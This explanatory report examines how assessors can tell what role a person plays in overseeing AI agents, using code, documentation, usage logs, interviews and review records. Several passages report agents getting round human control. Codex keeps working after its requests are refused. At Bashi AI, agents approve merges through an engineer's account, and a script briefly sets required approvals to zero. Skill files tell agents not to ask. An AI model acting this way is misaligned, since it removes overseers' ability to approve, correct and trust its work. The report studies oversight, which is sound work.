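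The new framework is better for assessors in one respect, because they can tell more from its code about what a person is asked to do. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer support application in which one agent handles refunds and another handles replacements. The developer marks the refund tool with `approval_mode="always_require"`. When the agent tries to use the tool, the software pauses, shows a person the details of the refund and waits for them to approve or reject it. If the agent needs something else, such as an order number, the software sends a different type of request, which appears as a question in the chat. The migration guide also covers a setting that makes a team of agents submit its plan for review.

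From these lines an assessor could tell that someone is an approver for refunds, which is much more than they could have learned from ALWAYS. They could tell less about the person's role in answering the chat questions, because the model writes them. The software sends a question whenever an agent finishes its turn without passing the case to another agent. The question might ask for a fact, such as an order number, or for a choice, such as whether the customer would prefer a refund or a replacement.

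The approval setting also doesn't specify who the approver is. In Microsoft's demonstration, the person who types "I need a refund for order 987654" also approves it. That is fine for a demonstration, but a real shop would want a member of staff to decide. The line of code that requires approval would be the same in both cases, because who can approve depends on the screens and logins around the agent.

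### Larger studies of code

Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend their method to every open-source AutoGen application, using AI to help with the grading. They don't appear to have published that study, but other researchers have since read the code of far more agents for related purposes.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They read the code, configuration, tests and documentation to record what the agents could do and which controls the developers had provided. In 148 projects an agent could run commands on the computer, and 137 of these had what the researchers call approval and authorisation controls.

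The two studies counted different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one, in which most applications never consulted the user. Cihon and colleagues graded how an application was set up, while Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control existed anywhere in the project. Dai and colleagues also counted controls that involve no human decision, such as requiring other programs to present a secret token before they can use the application. Therefore, at most 137 of these projects ask a person for approval before running a command.

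Dai and colleagues' more useful finding for human control is that developers often protect one route to an action and leave another less clearly protected. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one might not cover the rest. In 123, the researchers identified a possible path by which an action checked during an interactive session could also happen in another mode, such as an automatic one. The bookkeeper might approve every payment that starts in the chat window and never see those that start from a schedule. Dai and colleagues treat these as cases that need review, since they didn't confirm that any control failed. They also say that finding a control in the code doesn't show that it works in use.

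*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* uses AI raters to search 1.53 million instruction files for lines that loosen or tighten human oversight. A researcher and a language model first labelled lines independently. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.67 to 0.82 after the labelling rules were clarified, which suggests that better rules might also have helped Cihon and colleagues' raters. A cheaper automatic classifier then labelled the whole collection. Its kappa against the final human labels was 0.65, and it missed about four in ten of the lines that loosened oversight. It found at least one such line in about one file in seventeen.

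The study also shows why a text search isn't enough. "Push without confirmation" tells a coding agent to publish its changes without asking, but forbids this if it appears under the heading "Never". The AI raters could often tell the two uses apart because they saw each line with its heading and the lines next to it. To name the bookkeeper's role, a rater would need much more context. It would have to connect the approval setting on the payment tool to the screen where the request appears, and then to the person who logs in to that screen, whose name is probably not in the code.

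## Can the role be read from documentation or from what developers declare?

Of the 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 are fully closed source, so outsiders can't grade them from their code, as Cihon and colleagues did with the AutoGen applications. To find out what these products leave for a person to do, outsiders have to rely on help pages, announcements, demonstration videos and other material the developers publish.

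Developers write help pages for users, so a page may state plainly what an assessor would otherwise have to piece together from code, such as whether the agent asks for approval before making a payment. But the page may be out of date or leave out awkward details.

### How the Index rates agents

Nine researchers compiled the Index, which came out in February 2026 and describes agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. Each agent had to be publicly available, useful for many kinds of task, and either popular or made by a large or prominent developer. It also had to reach at least L2 on the five-role scale, so the Index can't show how common less autonomous products are.

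The researchers filled in 45 fields for every agent, or 1,350 in all. One field gives the autonomy level. Others record which actions need approval and how a user can follow or stop the agent's work. Another covers the user's functions, adapted from Tomsett and colleagues.

The annotators used only public sources. They opened accounts and looked at product interfaces where they could, but they ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. Their ratings therefore reflect what developers have disclosed about a person's role, which may differ from the person's actual role when the agent is running.

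Platforms where customers build their own agents were harder to rate because one platform can produce thousands of different agents. The annotators noted the defaults and rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, which is the most permissive configuration or close to it.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, each annotator covered certain fields across all 30 agents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They also used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes. The companies had four weeks to correct a draft. About 23 percent replied, but only 4 of the 30 agents received substantive comments, so for most products the developer neither confirmed nor disputed the level.

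### The levels in the Index

The Index's summary puts chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. It puts enterprise agents at L1 to L2 during design and often at L3 to L5 once deployed. The entries for individual products fit these ranges less neatly.

| Product | Type | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chat assistant | L1–L4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Chat assistant | L2–L4 |
| Perplexity Comet | Browser agent | L4–L5 |
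| Zapier Agents | Enterprise platform | L1–L3 in design, L3–L4 in use |
| HubSpot Breeze | Enterprise platform | L1–L3 in design, L5 with automatic triggers |

The chat assistants rated L1 to L3 work in turns, carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the user's next message. The paper names only three such products (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT), and two others in the same category, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, reach L4. The level can also change within an ordinary chat product. The paper rates regular chat at L1 and "deep research", in which the assistant works on its own to write a long report, at L3 to L5. A user who types both requests into the same box may not notice that their role has changed.

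Browser agents got higher ratings because their users can do little while the agent works. The paper gives two examples, Comet and Browser Use, which carry out a request from start to finish and offer no easy way to redirect them. (The AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise platform, so the categories are not a very firm guide.)

On enterprise platforms, a person typically sets the agent's triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas, sometimes with an AI helper. An incoming email or a change in a database then starts the agent. On six of the platforms, agents can run without human involvement during the task.

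The two ratings for an enterprise platform, "L1–L2 in design, L3–L5 in use", may describe different people. An administrator who builds an invoice agent with an AI helper is an operator or collaborator while building it. A bookkeeper who had no part in the design may first encounter the agent when it is already paying bills. The bookkeeper never had control of the agent, but readers could take the ratings to mean that one person gradually hands over control.

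### A coding agent and a sales agent

According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent is most like a simple chatbot when in "plan mode". With automatic approval on, it can take many steps without the user's consent, though it still asks for clarification. The user can stop it at any time and follow a summary of its reasoning and a list of its current tasks.

L4 is an odd label for the most autonomous of these settings, because the user at L4 is supposed to be an approver, and a user who has switched approvals off has nothing to approve. The label roughly fits the Index's short definition, which mentions only blockers, but on the fuller description by Feng and colleagues this user is closer to a consultant. L1 is also a doubtful label for plan mode, since at L1 the user should be doing the planning.

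These arguments concern a difference of one level up or down. The width of the range matters more, because L1 to L4 covers every role except observer, and an overnight job with no questions allowed would add that role too.

Claude Code's rating of L1 to L4 is so broad that it remained accurate after a 2026 change to who reviews the agent's actions. When the annotators wrote the entry, Claude Code needed permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. A programmer who had never changed the settings went from approving commands and edits to approving few or none.

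The new default didn't reach everyone at once; enterprise customers, for example, initially had to opt in. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the default also depends on the software's version and how a person runs it, and a session falls back to manual approval if the automatic mode isn't available. To work out a programmer's role from the documentation, an assessor would need to know the date, the plan, the version and whether the programmer or an administrator had chosen a different setting.

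HubSpot Breeze has a narrower rating in use, but it still describes only some customers. Companies build Breeze agents by filling in templates, mostly to work with their own customer records and internal tools. HubSpot requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can work in the background without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rates this kind of agent L5. Another customer may have someone approve every action.

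HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* explains how to make an agent a step in an automated workflow and use its output to update records. HubSpot's help pages also describe running an agent by hand from an inbox, where the customer enters the inputs and reviews the output. The same agent could therefore have a user who starts every run and reads every result, or have no user involved.

HubSpot also notes that custom agents can only read information until the customer turns on write access. This default doesn't change the autonomy level, because an agent can read records unattended, but it greatly limits what the agent can do when nobody is watching.

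The notes next to a level can be more useful than the level itself. The AI Agent Index lists *Zapier Agents* as L3–L4, and its notes explain that these agents run in the background once configured but contact the user when they are blocked or something is ambiguous. A customer can learn from the notes, but not from the level alone, that somebody should be available to answer questions.

### Approval, monitoring and stopping

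The Index's other fields on control often come closer to describing a role. Three command-line coding agents require confirmation for actions such as editing files. Four browser agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a "watch mode", in which the user oversees critical actions as they happen.

An assessor can use these details to assign a role to each action, which the range for the whole product doesn't show. If a browser agent waits for the user's consent before every payment, the user is an approver of payments, even if they can't redirect the agent while it compares prices.

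Information on monitoring was less complete. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six show a summary of their reasoning without tool-use details. For many enterprise platforms, the annotators couldn't tell from public sources whether a customer can follow an individual run. This gap is serious for products that can reach L5, because an observer's work is mostly reading the log.

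Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) have none, although they work autonomously. Some enterprise platforms only let a company stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A company that wanted to halt one suspicious payment might have to shut down its customer service agent as well.

The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information about a feature, and "None" when they had confirmed that the product lacks it. An agent with "no documented way to stop" may therefore still be stoppable. For example, a HubSpot customer can presumably switch off the workflow that starts an agent, whether or not a help page describes this as stopping the agent.

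The 20 agents with documented controls have the opposite problem, because the annotators didn't test those controls. A help page can establish that an agent has a stop button, but not that the button works halfway through a bank transfer or that the bookkeeper knows where it is.

Documentation covers control better than many other subjects. The annotators found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, mostly about safety testing or how agents identify themselves and behave on the web. Developers probably write more about approvals because customers can't use the product without understanding them.

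### How reliable are the levels?

The annotators recorded discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, or 2.7 percent. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower agreement among Cihon and colleagues' raters. Those raters each gave their own grades first, while the Index's second annotator reviewed an existing answer, and a reviewer is likely to let a plausible answer stand. Many of the Index's fields are also easy to fill in, such as the developer's name or the price.

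The autonomy level has no separate figure and accounts for only 30 of the entries, so the reviewers could in principle have disputed every level without exceeding the total of 37. Wide ranges also make agreement easier. Two people who disagree about whether a programmer is a collaborator or a consultant can both accept "L1–L4".

Kevin Feng, who devised the scale with McDonald and Zhang, also co-authored the Index and helped with the annotations. His involvement is a reason to expect that the scale was applied as intended. It also means that the Index doesn't test whether a buyer or regulator working only from the published definitions would choose the same levels.

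The Index's entry requirement treats L2 as equivalent to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3, but the two may not match. An agent that pays small invoices and holds large ones for a bookkeeper to approve can count as A.3, yet the bookkeeper's role is approver, which is L4, two levels above L2.

People who use the ratings also tend to simplify them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", which requires reducing each range to a single rating, presumably the highest. This is a reasonable way to pick out agents that deserve safety testing, but it doesn't show that the users of those 13 products are mostly observers.

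The ratings are also getting old. The Index's website accepts corrections, but in June 2026 it still showed the 2025 edition, and there seems to be no later one.

The levels are still useful. A buyer can learn from Comet's range of L4 to L5 that they shouldn't expect to steer it while it works. Buyers can learn more about the person's role when the range is narrower.

### When the assessor declares the level

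A company's own staff can find out what the Index's annotators couldn't, such as which approvals are switched on and who should answer the agent's questions. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026 for in-house agents, relies on this knowledge.

The assessor picks one of the five autonomy levels from a menu. They then score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how much authority it has to act, how many systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. The answers produce a risk tier:

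- High, if any dimension scores 3 or the level is L5.
- Medium, if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. L3 or L4 also raises a borderline case from low to medium.
- Low, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Higher tiers have stricter controls. Controls at the medium tier include a kill switch and closer monitoring. Those at the high tier include outside validation and regulatory reporting, and the organisation's board may have to approve the agent before deployment.

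The framework's paper gives a worked example for each type of agent. Its transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, is at L3 because it tends to rely on people's preferences while acting by itself. It scores 2 for autonomy, memory and data sensitivity and 1 for the other nine dimensions, for a total of 15 and an average of 1.25. The highest score is 2, so the agent is medium risk.

The example gives a transaction agent 1 for "action authority", but the rubric reserves that score for agents that only read or advise. Authority to carry out transactions scores 3, so an agent that can send money should be high risk, whatever its other scores. The paper describes its examples as illustrative, but an assessor who copied these scores for the bookkeeper's invoice agent, which is also a transaction agent, would put it in the wrong tier and might choose L4.

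The level the assessor declared has made no difference so far, and under ARC's rules it seldom can. The tier is the highest single dimension score unless the declared level raises it. The average never affects the tier, because it is 1 when every dimension scores 1, and any score of 2 already puts the agent at medium.

| Highest score on any dimension | Tier at L1 or L2 | Tier at L3 or L4 | Tier at L5 |
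|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low, or medium if borderline | High |
| 2 | Medium | Medium | High |
| 3 | High | High | High |

The assessor's choice of level matters only when it is between L4 and L5, and only for agents with no score of 3. For most agents, it doesn't matter whether the assessor calls the bookkeeper an operator or an approver.

This choice can be hard. Suppose a different agent only records invoices in the accounts, never scores above 2, and makes each entry after ten minutes unless the bookkeeper objects. Feng and colleagues' scale has no exact place for a veto, so an assessor could defend either L4, which gives a medium tier, or L5, which gives a high tier. An assessor from the team that built the agent has a reason to pick L4, because it avoids going to the board.

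ARC's autonomy dimension handles this case better than the menu of levels does. An agent scores 2 if it acts but a person can intervene, and 3 if there is no real-time oversight, so a ten-minute veto scores 2 as long as somebody is there to use it. The dimension also makes the menu largely redundant, because a consistent assessor who picks L5 will also give the agent a 3 for autonomy.

The paper acknowledges that people may interpret the scores differently. It reports no trial in which several assessors rated the same agent, and the rules don't require assessors to support the chosen level with settings or screenshots. Staff may know more than an outside annotator, but a reader of the finished form can't tell whether they used that knowledge.

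For coding assistants, the assessor also chooses one of four deployment models: tools that only suggest code, agents that need approval to change files, agents that may skip approvals, and agents with access to live systems. The choice doesn't affect the tier, but it gives the assessor something concrete to compare with the level. A similar list for invoice agents might be "drafts only", "pays after approval", "pays unless someone objects" and "pays and reports". An assessor would find it easier to choose correctly from that list than from L1 to L5, and an auditor would find the choice easier to check.

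### Files that developers write for agents

Developers also write documentation for the agents. A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers put what it needs to know in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which it loads at the start. These files can contain instructions about when to ask a person, and in open-source projects anyone can read them. An assessor might reasonably treat them as a statement of the programmer's role.

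*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checks how well such files match the code. It covers two kinds of statement about how a project's code is organised. The first names a file or folder, as in "database access is in this folder". The second is a rule about which parts of the code may use which other parts or outside libraries. The paper doesn't cover instructions about human control.

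The locations given in the files are usually correct. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is, taken from projects on GitHub. They couldn't find the file or folder in 5.3 percent of cases, but many of these were examples or placeholders that their software had picked up by mistake. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that about 2.2 percent of the statements were wrong. The comparable figure for READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for people, was 3.5 percent.

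Developers, or their agents, also kept these statements fairly current. Of the statements that were correct when written, 2.6 percent became wrong during the study because somebody moved or deleted the file, though the researchers followed a typical statement for less than two months. Someone fixed 61 percent of the statements that became wrong, usually in the same change that moved the code, but the rest tended to stay wrong.

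Rules were less accurate. The researchers found 184 rules that a program could test, and confirmed that 33 of them (18 percent) were already broken when they were written. One instruction file banned agents from using a library in business code that already used it in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe the code the team wanted rather than the code it had, and most of the files didn't mention the difference.

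An instruction such as "ask before deploying" is more like one of these rules than a statement about where a file is. It records what somebody wanted, so an assessor can't confirm it by looking for a folder. A developer may not have thought about the instruction either, since about a quarter of the files in the study were first added in a change that showed traces of a coding agent.

The comparison is limited because the broken rules mostly conflicted with old code, while an instruction to ask concerns what the agent does next. After the rules were written, 7,480 changes touched code that they covered, and Ghimire and Damian confirmed that only 14 broke a rule. Agents had visibly helped with 5 of the 14, a higher share than for other changes, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. People and agents may follow a written rule in new work even where old code breaks it,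 and the same could be true of an instruction to ask.

An agent may also load shared "skills", which are instruction files from outside the project. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* reports that about one in seventeen of the skills it examined has a line that reduces human control. An assessor who has read the product's help pages and the project's instruction file therefore still needs a list of the skills the deployer has installed.

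## What do artifacts miss about the person's part in practice?

An assessor who read everything available about a coding agent, including its code, help pages, deployer settings and installed skills, would know which actions require the programmer's consent, but not whether the programmer reads the requests. The software provides a role, but the person may perform all of it or very little. The limits of code inspection that Cihon and colleagues list mostly concern what the agent does when it runs, so they account for only part of this gap.

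### Approving less and interrupting more

The largest study of agents in use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Some of its data come from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions. The rest come from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't reliably group those requests into sessions, so it examined 998,481 tool calls individually. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the material and didn't read it themselves.

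The researchers measured autonomy by timing Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls this an imperfect measure, since a faster model shortens turns even if nobody's role changes. Turn length is also a poor guide to the person's role because it doesn't show whether the user is following the agent's work, which they may do throughout a long turn or not at all during a short one.

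Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced people.

Experienced users appear to oversee the agent less if only approvals are counted, and more if only interruptions are counted. A change of role would explain both trends. A programmer who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next command. With approvals off, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake while the agent is working. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person's control has changed from a gate to a switch. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a person who mainly comments and interrupts is close to a consultant.

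The new role may still protect people less well than the old one, because an approval gate stops a deletion before it happens, while an interruption may come too late. An interruption also doesn't always show that the user was paying close attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), but in 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often notice without reading its work. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It reports the two trends separately, so readers can't tell how many of the interruptions came in sessions with approvals off.

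When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who worked without approvals had usually chosen to. Since the default changed in August, a beginner can work that way without choosing to and without the experience that users who made the choice tended to have.

The study covers one company's models. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, a conclusion that suits the company, which sells agents that can work for long stretches. The conclusion may still be right, but outsiders can't check it against the private sessions.

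The results may also not apply to bookkeepers. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can let an agent work and check afterwards because they can test its code before releasing it, but a bookkeeper can't test a payment to find out whether the supplier is genuine.

### How often the agent asks, and whether it asks at the right time

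Code can show that an agent is able to ask questions, but not how often it does. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which treats the user as a consultant. It requested credentials or access in 12 percent and approval in 11 percent, both of which treat the user as an approver.

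*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted more often than the agent asked, which is the reverse of Anthropic's result.

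Anthropic's sample covers ordinary users up to early 2026, while the other covers developers who were early adopters and published their logs, with sessions running into September. Even so, two studies of the same product reach different conclusions about how often it consults people, and an assessor couldn't resolve the disagreement between them by reading the product's code.

Neither study shows whether the agent asked when it should have. Anthropic says Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. A timely question might have prevented some of these complaints, but others were probably about ordinary bugs. Tests like the one by Trinh and colleagues provide better evidence because the researchers know what information is missing.

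The complaints do show that people exercise a lot of control after the agent has stopped, which a count of interruptions leaves out. They were about as frequent in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code the user kept, so someone who writes no code may still be directing the work closely.

Even the company that runs the model can't always tell whether a person is involved. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of the tool calls from other companies' software had a human in the loop in some way. Its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none, which probably inflates the estimate. The estimate may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff could review the agent's work later in software that Anthropic can't see.

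### What developers do when they oversee agents

Interviews can explain some of what the logs leave out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the first author interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers who used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

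The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, they set limits and wrote instructions. They then worked out a plan with it, often dividing the job into small pieces. Some watched the agent while it worked, and they reviewed the result afterwards. (The researchers had asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so this division partly reflects their questions.)

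The first kind leaves traces in settings and instruction files, and the second may leave a saved plan. Watching leaves no trace unless the person intervenes, and reviewing may leave only a click.

The developers rarely watched the agent, and most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small, so checking at the end was easier. The developers' behavior could still be consistent with Anthropic's view that frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring, since even experienced users let about nine turns in ten run without interrupting.

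Review was the most common form of oversight. The developers shortened it by treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming summaries. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a record of that review would look the same as an expert's.

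How closely people checked also depended on the work. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. An assessor who knew only their settings might assign both developers the same role.

Sometimes people didn't use a control they had because it worked badly. One developer found that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. The product lets the developer request changes, as a consultant can, but in practice they rely on the stop button.

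### What happens at a permission request

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked what people do when an agent requests permission. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same habits. The 107 who reached the questions about permission requests could choose more than one answer.

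| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

All of these people may have identical approval gates. Many also vary their attention, with 76.6 percent saying they check more carefully when the agent is about to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is reassuring about people who approve payments, if the self-reports are accurate. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and most people are reluctant to admit that they approve without reading.

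It is harder to tell whether people understand the requests. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Of the survey respondents, 62.6 percent sometimes questioned whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action and then seen the agent do something unexpected. Salerno and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood their agents, so direct evidence of how well they understand a particular request is still lacking.

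Time pressure can make an approver more like an observer. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline said they wouldn't read anything, and would release the code if it worked when they tested it. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. In these cases the agent still waits for approval, but the person no longer uses the approval step to decide anything.

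There is much less evidence about authority to refuse. Approval settings can't show whether an employee can turn down an agent's request when a manager wants the work finished. The two interview studies don't show this either, and neither set out to ask about it. The question matters for the temp who covers for the bookkeeper, and for employers that the EU AI Act requires to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary authority.

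A refusal may also achieve less than the person expects. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent may have found a legitimate alternative. Still, a person who clicks "deny" may want to rule out a whole approach, while the software blocks only one command. An assessor who finds the button in the code can't tell from it what users think the button does.

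### How habits drift

How carefully the same person approves requests can also change over months, or within an afternoon. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests were all alike, while another grew more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

Anthropic published further figures in August, when it announced the new default for Claude Code. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But the difference suggests that people may use the power to shape plans more than the power to block commands, even when the product gives them both.

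Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, and the result favours the automated check that Anthropic was promoting. The decline within sessions is still hard to dismiss, and nobody could have predicted it from the approval setting, which stayed the same throughout.

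Some drift is visible in users' settings files. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. An assessor who could read a user's file would see such a rule, but the file might be out of date within weeks, and it wouldn't show whether the user had stopped reading approval requests.

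### What commits and pull requests record

Programmers save their changes as commits and often submit them to colleagues in a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main code. Anyone can read these records in open-source projects. They seem a promising place to look for the person's role because they show what happened, not just what the software allows.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the traces that coding agents leave in software projects. Configuration files may show which actions need a developer's approval, and a commit may name the agent as co-author. But a commit contains only the end result, so it seldom shows whether the developer supervised the agent closely or edited its code. More than 40 percent of the projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits.

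Records of reviews are more informative, but they are easy to misread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects merged an average of 34.5 percent of their agents' pull requests without any human review, compared with 30.5 percent of people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agents' pull requests that got a review, 58 percent were reviewed only by other agents. But people can inspect a pull request without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody looked at it.

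Differences between products can be misleading too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents. People had visibly given feedback or made edits in 29 of the 49 from Copilot, but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex favours private revision, while Copilot tends to revise its work publicly in the pull request. The difference may therefore reflect where people talk to the agent more than how much they check, though Codex users may also check less.

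It can be unclear whose work a person is reviewing. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the submitter also merged 78 percent of agents' merged pull requests and 58 percent of people's. Such counts can't show whether a person who started an agent was reviewing another author's work or their own. That depends on whether the agent is considered the author or only a tool, an ambiguity that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* raises.

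An approval under a person's name may not come from that person either. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied the records of Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, had such an approval. But 71 of them had only approvals that agents had submitted through Manji's account.

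Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents. He didn't record which, so even he can't say how many of the 71 changes a person approved. This real company's records had the same problem as those in the earlier invented example, where a finance agent approved payments and the bookkeeper only read its log. The company's records also looked like evidence that two people had been involved.

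The other 192 merges had approvals from the company's two engineers, but one engineer used agents to read the code and draft the reviews, then checked the findings before deciding. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that a problem was fixed, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals and both changes were merged without the fix. This is one small company's experience, told by a person at the centre of it, but other companies whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap in their records.

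Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. An assessor could then tell that a person had approved a change, but not what that person had read.

### What artifacts can still settle

Artifacts still set the limits of a person's role, because nobody can use a control that was never built. If an invoice agent has no way to hold a payment, even a careful bookkeeper with plenty of time can't be an approver.

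Usage records alone can't establish those limits. If a bookkeeper never rejects a payment, the log doesn't show whether the screen has a reject button, but an assessor can check for one in a few minutes.

The limits also make a practical difference. At Bashi AI, while administrators could skip the approval rule, only 103 of 391 merges had both a valid approval and a passed test. Once the rule applied to everyone, including administrators, every merge into the main code had both. The setting couldn't make anyone read the changes, but it prevented merges without any approval.

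An assessor has to look beyond the agent to find these limits, because a team's review rule or a bank's second-signature requirement can add control that doesn't appear in the agent's own code.

The agent must also be unable to remove a limit. Before the rule at Bashi AI stayed on, agents working through Manji's account could change it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. An assessor who read the settings before or after those ten seconds would have found the approval requirement in place.

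## Can a role be tested by running the agent with a person present?

Code can show that an agent must get consent before sending a payment, but whether it asks about anything else depends on its behavior while running. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user, who may be a human or an AI, records every contribution in a log or diary.

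The evaluator chooses a pass mark, T, and first runs the agent alone. If the agent scores at least T, it is at L5 and its user is an observer. If it falls short, the user starts doing what an approver does, such as granting or refusing consent, and the agent tries again. In later rounds, the user adds the work of a consultant, then a collaborator, and finally an operator. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator compares the log with the descriptions of the five roles and assigns a level.

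Suppose an evaluator gives an invoice agent 100 test invoices and sets T at 80 percent. The scores below are invented.

| Round | What the bookkeeper does | Invoices handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 55% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 70% |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences | 84% |

The agent passes once the bookkeeper acts as a consultant, so it is at L3, and the evaluator doesn't need to try the other two roles. Testing an L1 agent would take all five rounds. To save time, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects, then reducing the help if the agent passes and increasing it if the agent fails. An evaluator who guessed L3 here would need only the rounds with 84 and 70 percent.

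A score of 84 percent on 100 invoices has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the agent's true success rate could be below 80 percent. With the same score, the evaluator would need about 320 invoices to be reasonably sure that the agent had passed.

The level also depends on T, which the evaluator chooses. With the same software and the same powers for the bookkeeper, the agent would be at L4 if T were 70 percent and at L5 if T were 50 percent.

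### Needing help and asking for it

The pass mark matters so much because the procedure finds the least help an agent needs to pass, which is close to measuring its capability. But Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, and an agent can be designed to get much more or much less help than it needs.

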